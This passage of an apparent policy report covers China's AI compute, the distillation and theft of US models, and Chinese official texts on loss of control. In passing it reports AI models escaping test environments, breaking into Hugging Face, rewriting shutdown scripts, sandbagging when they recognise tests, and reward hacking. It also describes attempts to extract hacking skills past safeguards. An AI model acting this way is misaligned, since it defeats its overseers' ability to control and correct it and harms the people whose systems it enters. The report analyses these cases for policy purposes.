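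Huawei does not publish that capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated it from satellite photographs. They identified the rooftop cooling units and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in total. Three of them seemed to be running, based partly on fans that appeared in the images as coloured ghosts, a sign that the blades were moving.

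The estimate assumes that each building at Horinger was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's total.

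The 7% figure also changes as the sites grow. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building should bring it back to 7% if it opens in late December, as Epoch expects. Abundant power can help Huawei add compute, but the compute grows less than the electricity use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that by early 2028 the site's electricity use will roughly double, to 351 megawatts, while its compute will rise by about three quarters.

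### Imports, smuggling and rented computers

China has much more compute than its own factories could have supplied. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that in 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them weakened to stay within American export limits, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs.

By May 2026 the United States had prohibited sales to Chinese customers of Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. It allowed sales of the older H200 under licence, reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a single customer that bought the full 75,000 could have nearly as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger.

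The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Exports would reach that level only if 40 customers each bought up to the cap, so the scenario is a warning about where looser rules could lead rather than a forecast. Still, a decision in Washington could change China's supply faster than SMIC or CXMT can.

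Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade statistics suggest that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

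Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. The same post on cloud rental found no cap on how much computing Chinese customers could use remotely, even on Blackwell chips, and nobody knows how much they use. The US House Select Committee on the CCP describes China as dependent on foreign cloud computing. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent on rented machines, the people best placed to switch it off might work for a different company in another country.

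The national gap is therefore hard to state as a single number. Epoch's customs data imply a ratio of about seven to one in favour of the United States. The post on cloud rental projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States, a gap of more than 20 to one. The estimates differ partly because Epoch's is based on where chips end up and the post's is based on who owns them.

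### Money

Large American technology companies invest much more per year than Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, according to figures in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

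This comparison is still rough, because companies differ in what they count as AI investment and one firm's spending does not represent a whole country's. There is little doubt about the American total. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for the year, or about 2% of US GDP. The Chinese state also spends heavily on domestic chips, and SMIC has received substantial support to make up for its low yields.

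Revenue affects how long companies can keep spending. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. This is close to the ratios for investment and compute, as expected, since revenue helps pay for chips and companies need chips to serve customers. The Chinese industry's focus on practical uses would make sense with so much less money, whatever its leaders thought about AGI.

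### Researchers

In 2017 the State Council listed a shortage of top researchers among China's weaknesses. The House committee now says that Beijing has some of the best AI engineering talent in the world. The engineering supports this claim, although a committee set up to scrutinise China has reasons to describe it as formidable. In written testimony for one of the committee's hearings, Kyle Chan described how Chinese developers design models to need less compute. Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. DeepSeek invented a less compute-intensive form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, and Z.ai and others adopted it. Moonshot developed another form that can handle texts of up to a million tokens.

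The chip shortage makes it harder for China to keep its AI researchers. In *America and China*, an opinion essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and much greater access to compute.

The number of human researchers may also come to matter less. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI systems take over research work, a country with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. An advantage in human researchers would then help China less each year, unless it also obtained the chips to run AI researchers.

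### Whether scarce compute prevents dangerous systems

A company with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments it needs to find better ways of training models. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among many machines.

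A country with fewer chips can also run fewer AI agents. Parrack puts the US chip advantage over China at nine to one and reasons that, with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. With more agents, there are more chances for one to misbehave, and the record of 2026 is consistent with this. Parrack notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. But the country with fewer chips can also run fewer AI systems to watch for intruders or monitor its own agents.

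For these reasons, China will probably have dangerous systems later and in smaller numbers, but it could still have some, because running a single agent takes very little compute compared with training. The low cost of the British institute's simulated network attacks shows this.

The strongest evidence against relying on scarcity comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in the Chinese technology press, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, was the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train,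 and many took far fewer.

Huawei's site at Horinger could in principle manage that. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 8 × 10^19 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

Training runs reach only part of their chips' theoretical speed. At a third of that speed, the run would take six weeks, so the number of chips would not prevent it. This estimate assumes that Huawei gave the whole site to one model and that the software worked, and DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests the software might not.

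Anthropic's figures support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, "most" models may not include the most capable ones. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. Second, and more seriously, the final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on compute.

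China's position depends a good deal on whether better methods stay secret. A Chinese company that has to discover each improvement itself also needs compute for all the failed experiments, so the American advantage in chips has its full effect. If the company can learn the method from a publication or a former employee, it needs compute for little more than the final run. That may be why an American compute advantage of seven or nine to one has produced a lead of only months in capability. The spread of methods also weakens any plan to prevent dangerous systems by watching large data centres, as backslashN argues, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to build them.

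A shortage of chips could make Chinese systems less safe. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes compute, and so does running a second model to monitor it. Parrack suggests that American developers could slow their research to a multiple of China's pace and use the rest of their chips for safety and security. A Chinese company trying to catch up has no such surplus, so testing takes chips away from research and paying customers. This gives it an incentive to test less, but a company that took the danger seriously could still put testing first.

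Kaplan's data suggest that a chip shortage might also do harm by pushing Chinese developers towards smaller models. Kaplan warns that developers who cannot enlarge the first stage of training will turn to smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through the later stages of training together, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one American company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

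## Copied, stolen and openly released models

A country can obtain AI abilities without developing them. Its companies can distil a foreign model, which means training their own model on its answers. Its spies can steal a model's weights, and anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model. American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distillation on a huge scale. There is far less public evidence of stolen weights. All three routes could make loss of control more likely, because a country may gain a powerful system faster than it gains people who understand it.

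### What the copier gets

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to prompts and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

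Distillation can't reproduce a whole model, because the weaker model learns only from answers to the questions its developer thought to ask. According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work, mostly the production of good training data. The developer still has to design the model, find the chips and do the rest of the training.

Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but possible to steal. A thief would have the complete model without needing the team, time and money that went into developing it, and could modify it freely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same things with the developer's permission.

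| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier lacks | Lag behind the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Some of the stronger model's skills, in the form of training examples | Its weights, most of its training data, its filters and monitoring, its developers' experience | Usually months |
| Weight theft | The complete model, including its safety training | Training data, filters and monitoring, test records, staff who know how the model fails | None at first, then growing as the developer moves on |
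| Open-weight download | The complete model, often with a technical paper | Much the same, though published research fills some of the gap | None behind the released model, which is itself months behind the best closed ones |

Distillation always involves some lag, because competitors can't query a model before its developer makes it available. After that they can move fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, but it still had to train, test and release a model of its own.

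A company can also protect a model from distillation by not selling it to the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Unreleased models can still be stolen, and someone who stole one would be ahead of every paying customer.

### The accusations of 2026

Suspicions about distillation date back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, though the attack Google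 cited involved only 100,000 queries, as Lawfare noted.

Anthropic's September report named four more companies and gave much larger figures:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
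| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The total also includes traffic that was not purely for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

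The US government took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo that also promised to share intelligence with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in another campaign. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the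 company offered no hard evidence of that link.

The US government has been slower to punish Chinese firms than to accuse them. TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. Anthropic banned accounts, began asking suspicious users to prove their identity and made Claude's displayed reasoning less useful for training.

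Chip controls may have more effect than any of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

The day after the advisory, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the advisory contained no evidence. The ministry's defence of distillation does not address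 the main complaint, since Anthropic also calls the technique legitimate and objects to the false accounts and the unauthorised copying. The article reports no answer from the ministry about the accounts.

### What was shown and what was inferred

The best-supported claim is that people at Chinese AI companies used Claude on a large scale through accounts that hid their identities. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Toner, who has no stake in Anthropic's sales, called the evidence of Chinese distillation strong. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for chip export controls.

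Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its product plans. Outsiders cannot confirm how the companies used the answers without seeing the training data.

Estimates of how much the copying contributed to China's progress rest mostly on inference. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. According to CyberScoop, the three agencies behind the September advisory took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. The published figures cannot settle the question because they count exchanges rather than the resulting improvement.

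ByteDance's progress is hard to explain by copying alone. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, the company reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Its Dola-Seed-2.0 model still came within 3% of the leading American model in Stanford's index.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how quickly officials drew inferences from the evidence. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted researchers who saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report supports a weaker claim. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot sent most of its diverted traffic to Claude Opus, an older and less capable line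 than Fable, and it described only Z.ai as targeting Fable.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence for distillation. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse at hacking, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about advanced hacking. Distillation is a reasonable guess, but the results would look the same if Moonshot hadn't worked much on hacking.

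Z.ai's case is more worrying. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American company's top model, which it judged less well protected. By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on the browser-flaw test. Nobody has shown how much of that score came from copying. But if Anthropic is right, one American company's strong safeguards protected only its own model.

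### Theft of weights

There is no publicly established case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. The thefts that Toner lists took other things:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Prosecutors had accused Ding of sharing secrets with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.
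- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* mentions that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos. Unauthorised access lasts only until the company closes the account, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can keep using it indefinitely.

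*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is much more pessimistic, arguing that American laboratories are too poorly protected to keep their most important work from China. It relies heavily on unnamed sources, so readers cannot check many of its claims. Its general warning is plausible, and Toner cites a 2024 RAND analysis that found many places where companies could improve their security immediately. But weak security doesn't show that a theft has happened.

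A successful theft could also stay secret, since the victim might not notice it or might not want to admit it. Alibaba's distillation campaign is a small piece of evidence that the company didn't have Claude's weights, because it would then have had little reason to conduct 151 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It is not evidence about what Chinese intelligence agencies may hold.

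### Whether copying makes loss of control more likely

A developer that builds a model from scratch sees it misbehave during training and tries to correct it. By release, the developer has test records, monitoring tools and staff who remember which corrections worked. A developer that copies the model gets similar abilities sooner than it could have developed them, but little of this knowledge. That is why a copied frontier model gave the imaginary careless country in the first section the highest risk of the three.

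Whoever copies a model may not know what the copy can do. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic is mainly worried about misuse, but a system trying to escape human control would also need hacking skills.

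Copying can also mislead people about which system they are using. Anthropic describes an IT operator who was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. The operator sent requests to DeepSeek, which passed them to Claude, along with working credentials for a Russian government database. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude misused the credentials. But Russian officials didn't know Claude was involved, so they could hardly have supervised it.

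One good reply to this argument is that stolen weights keep their safety training, because that training is part of the weights. At first, a stolen model would behave much like the original and refuse the same requests, lacking only the outer filters and monitoring. But a government that stole a model to attack foreign networks would have an obvious reason to remove its refusals, and changing a model can have side effects that the new owners wouldn't know to look for.

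Copiers also usually encounter new dangers after the original developer does. OpenAI publicly described how its models broke into Hugging Face, within about a week of the event, so Chinese developers could read about the problem before they had models that strong. This early warning depends on American companies publishing what goes wrong. Toner urged the senators not to let companies use fear of copying as an excuse for secrecy about risks. Test results and explanations of why a company thinks its model is safe, for example, overlap very little with the trade secrets that copiers want.

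The delay gives no protection if someone steals an unreleased model. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in was unreleased at the time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A thief who had taken it a month earlier would have had a model that could break out of its test environment before OpenAI knew it could.

Finally, many copiers know a lot about AI. Toner describes Chinese AI scientists as genuinely innovative, and a company needs considerable skill to turn millions of collected answers into a good model. A ministry that receives stolen weights, or the Russian developers who build on Chinese weights, are therefore in more danger of owning a system they don't understand than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Of the three routes, distillation has by far the strongest evidence but is probably the least dangerous in this respect.

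### Open-weight releases and the Hugging Face break-in

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so nobody needs to steal them. A developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a closed model can repair the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't recall the original or stop users from removing its safeguards. The British AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk of losing control of open models is also persistent and irreversible, since no company or government could shut down every copy of a faulty one.

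Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for as long as they like and study its inner workings without asking anyone. They need the company's cooperation to do this with a closed model. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to the British institute before release.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents that left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished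 the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models at hacking but still good enough for this work. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, though it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. American developers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders less restricted access. That wouldn't help a company unwilling to send its attack data to anyone else.

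The US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models that same month. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow, partly because an estimated 80% of start-ups that use open models depend on Chinese ones. It also points out that the escaped models were American and ran on American chips in an American data centre. A ban could keep some dangerous Chinese systems out of American companies, but it would not affect anyone who downloads the same weights elsewhere, including in China and Russia.

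## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about losing control

Chinese officials have talked publicly about AI escaping human control since at least 2023. In July of that year, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The quotation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of such statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence.

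Official descriptions of the danger have become more specific since then, though most appear in speeches, essays and nonbinding guidance. They are still relevant to whether China would respond to a dangerous system in time, because officials are more likely to prepare for a failure they expect.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. According to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic proposal.

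Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a future problem. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

In version 2.0, from September 2025, the scenario begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the same version says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would help only if the system had not already copied itself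 to somebody else's computers.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. The biggest change is that the framework now treats loss of control as a risk of existing models, not only of future AI. TC260 lists behaviour that people don't expect among these risks. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

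A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of their isolated environment to raise their test scores and got into real systems outside it.

The last example resembles the American incidents of summer 2026. TC260 doesn't name the companies, and the examples in the box come from press and industry reports, not from its own tests. So its drafters evidently follow foreign incidents closely, but that doesn't show whether anyone in the Chinese government has looked for the same behaviour in Chinese models.

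Version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and an entry on agents that launch unrequested cyberattacks while pursuing a legitimate task. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, says the main difference from earlier versions is the closer attention to agents and to AI in robots and other machines.

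The preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of this, and that people should watch whether progress outruns their ability to predict and control it. American laboratories say they are doing this kind of work, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as science fiction than Version 1.0's self-aware machine.

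But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in version 3.0, and tells regulators to leave developers room to make and correct mistakes. It wants to prevent loss of control without slowing the industry much.

No version of the framework is binding. Readers abroad can easily miss this, partly because databases of AI policy have to fit the framework into categories designed for laws. One such database, AGORA, lists version 1.0 as "enacted" in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. TC260's separate ethics guidelines of May 2026, which emphasise human leadership over AI systems, are also only a reference document, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

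Chinese guidance can become rules quickly, however. Wen expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of technical standards needed to implement it, and Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards were in force by October 2025. They covered the labelling of AI-generated content rather than loss of control. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

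### Xi Jinping, Chen Yixin and Qiushi

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that with AI advancing so fast, "we must" keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

The speech has no legal force, but Xi heads the party, the state and the armed forces, and Chinese officials take their priorities and often their wording from what he says. Within two months, TC260 included the speech's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, in the same order, in version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control. The speech's main practical effect may turn out to be that an official who wants a budget for shutdown drills can now quote the country's leader.

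In the speech, Xi called for precautions but didn't say how likely AI was to escape human control. In the July edition of its collection, MIRI introduced the quotation by saying Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control", which made the speech sound more dramatic than it was. By October, MIRI had improved the introduction by cutting that phrase, and it kept the quotation.

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which is also responsible for catching foreign spies. In an essay for a government outlet on 13 September 2026, he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in every area, The Straits Times reports. Such an attack would be misuse if Americans directed it, or a loss of control by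 American developers if a model escaped and attacked Chinese networks by itself. Neither case involves China losing control of a Chinese system, so the essay is evidence of alarm about powerful AI but little evidence of how Beijing views its own.

The most alarming language so far came from Qiushi, the party's leading theory journal, in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and its abilities grow very rapidly, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its members, so the editors probably would not have printed the warning if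 the leadership thought it absurd. The essay does not, however, give any company or ministry a new duty.

| Text | Standing of the author or publisher | Binding? | Main danger described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Standards committee under the CAC | No | Future AI that seeks power |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same, with the national computer emergency centre | No | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
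| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Head of party, state and armed forces | No, but officials follow it | Loss of control, abuse and malicious use |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Minister of state security | No | American models that threaten Chinese infrastructure |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee under the CAC | No | Agents that break rules, AI that improves itself |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | The party's theory journal | No | An intelligence explosion |

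### Anquan, safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from attack. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the framework's title and as "security" in the committee's name. The *anquan* risks listed in version 3.0 include models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips.

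The choice of translation misleads people in both directions. Someone who hears that China has published three "AI safety" frameworks may picture documents about runaway AI, when much of the text is about false answers, illegal content, leaked personal data and faulty components. If the same title is translated as "AI security", readers may expect only censorship and hacking, and never reach the passage on models that refuse to shut down. Chen's demand for stronger "AI security" might have been translated as a demand for stronger "AI safety".

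A better word to look for is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", although it is also ambiguous. In version 3.0, TC260 applies it to agents, but also to a single robot that malfunctions among others in a warehouse or on a production line. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning in version 2.0 about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The warning is about terrorists who could learn from an AI system, which is misuse. Counting uses of the term in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate the concern about AI that resists its operators.

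### Evidence that loss of control ranks low

The clearest official ranking comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that has a central role in Chinese AI standards and testing. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, summarises a 58-page report that CAICT published in November 2025. CAICT proposed to rank risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is:

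| Priority | What CAICT put there |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that current systems already show |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries: less severe, but likely |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI: very severe, but unlikely soon |
| Low | Uses still at an experimental stage, or threats of limited scope |

Data leaks therefore rank above loss of control. This ranking depends on how much weight likelihood gets. To use invented numbers, if losing control of an advanced system would do 10,000 times the harm of a typical data leak and was a thousandth as likely, its expected harm would still be ten times greater. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

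The ranking is also a year old. CAICT published it before the break-in at Hugging Face and before Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British test environment. Those events make "unlikely soon" harder to defend for the milder forms of loss of control, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is near. The ranking is good evidence of what one important institution thought in late 2025, but its view may have changed since.

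There is stronger evidence that the government is concerned about content. Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive material has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. A model that passes all of these compliance tests could still try to disable its own shutdown script.

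Officials presented version 3.0 to the public in much the same way. Three days after TC260 published a text on models that deceive and escape, 央广网, the state radio network's website, ran an explainer titled *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In it, an official at a CAC technical centre named the gaps that most needed attention. The official wanted more routine testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, and better handling of problems that cut across data security and privacy. The explainer mentions content identification and traceability but doesn't use the word *shikong*.

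A list of new AI dangers in the state newspaper Global Times had a similar emphasis. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026), which covered a January cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu, listed polluted data, illegal content, ideological infiltration, deepfakes, leaks of private information and copyright disputes, among other things, but not loss of control. At the same meeting Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that the country that gets AI into wide use most efficiently will win the AI race, and that power companies, banks and government offices will hold back until they know what an AI error would cost and who would be liable. On this view *anquan* is a condition for selling AI. That could lead developers to test carefully for faults that customers notice and much less for rare ones that they don't.

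### Scientists who warn publicly

Some prominent Chinese scientists go much further than the official texts. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. That year Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. According to MIRI, Zeng said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

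Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

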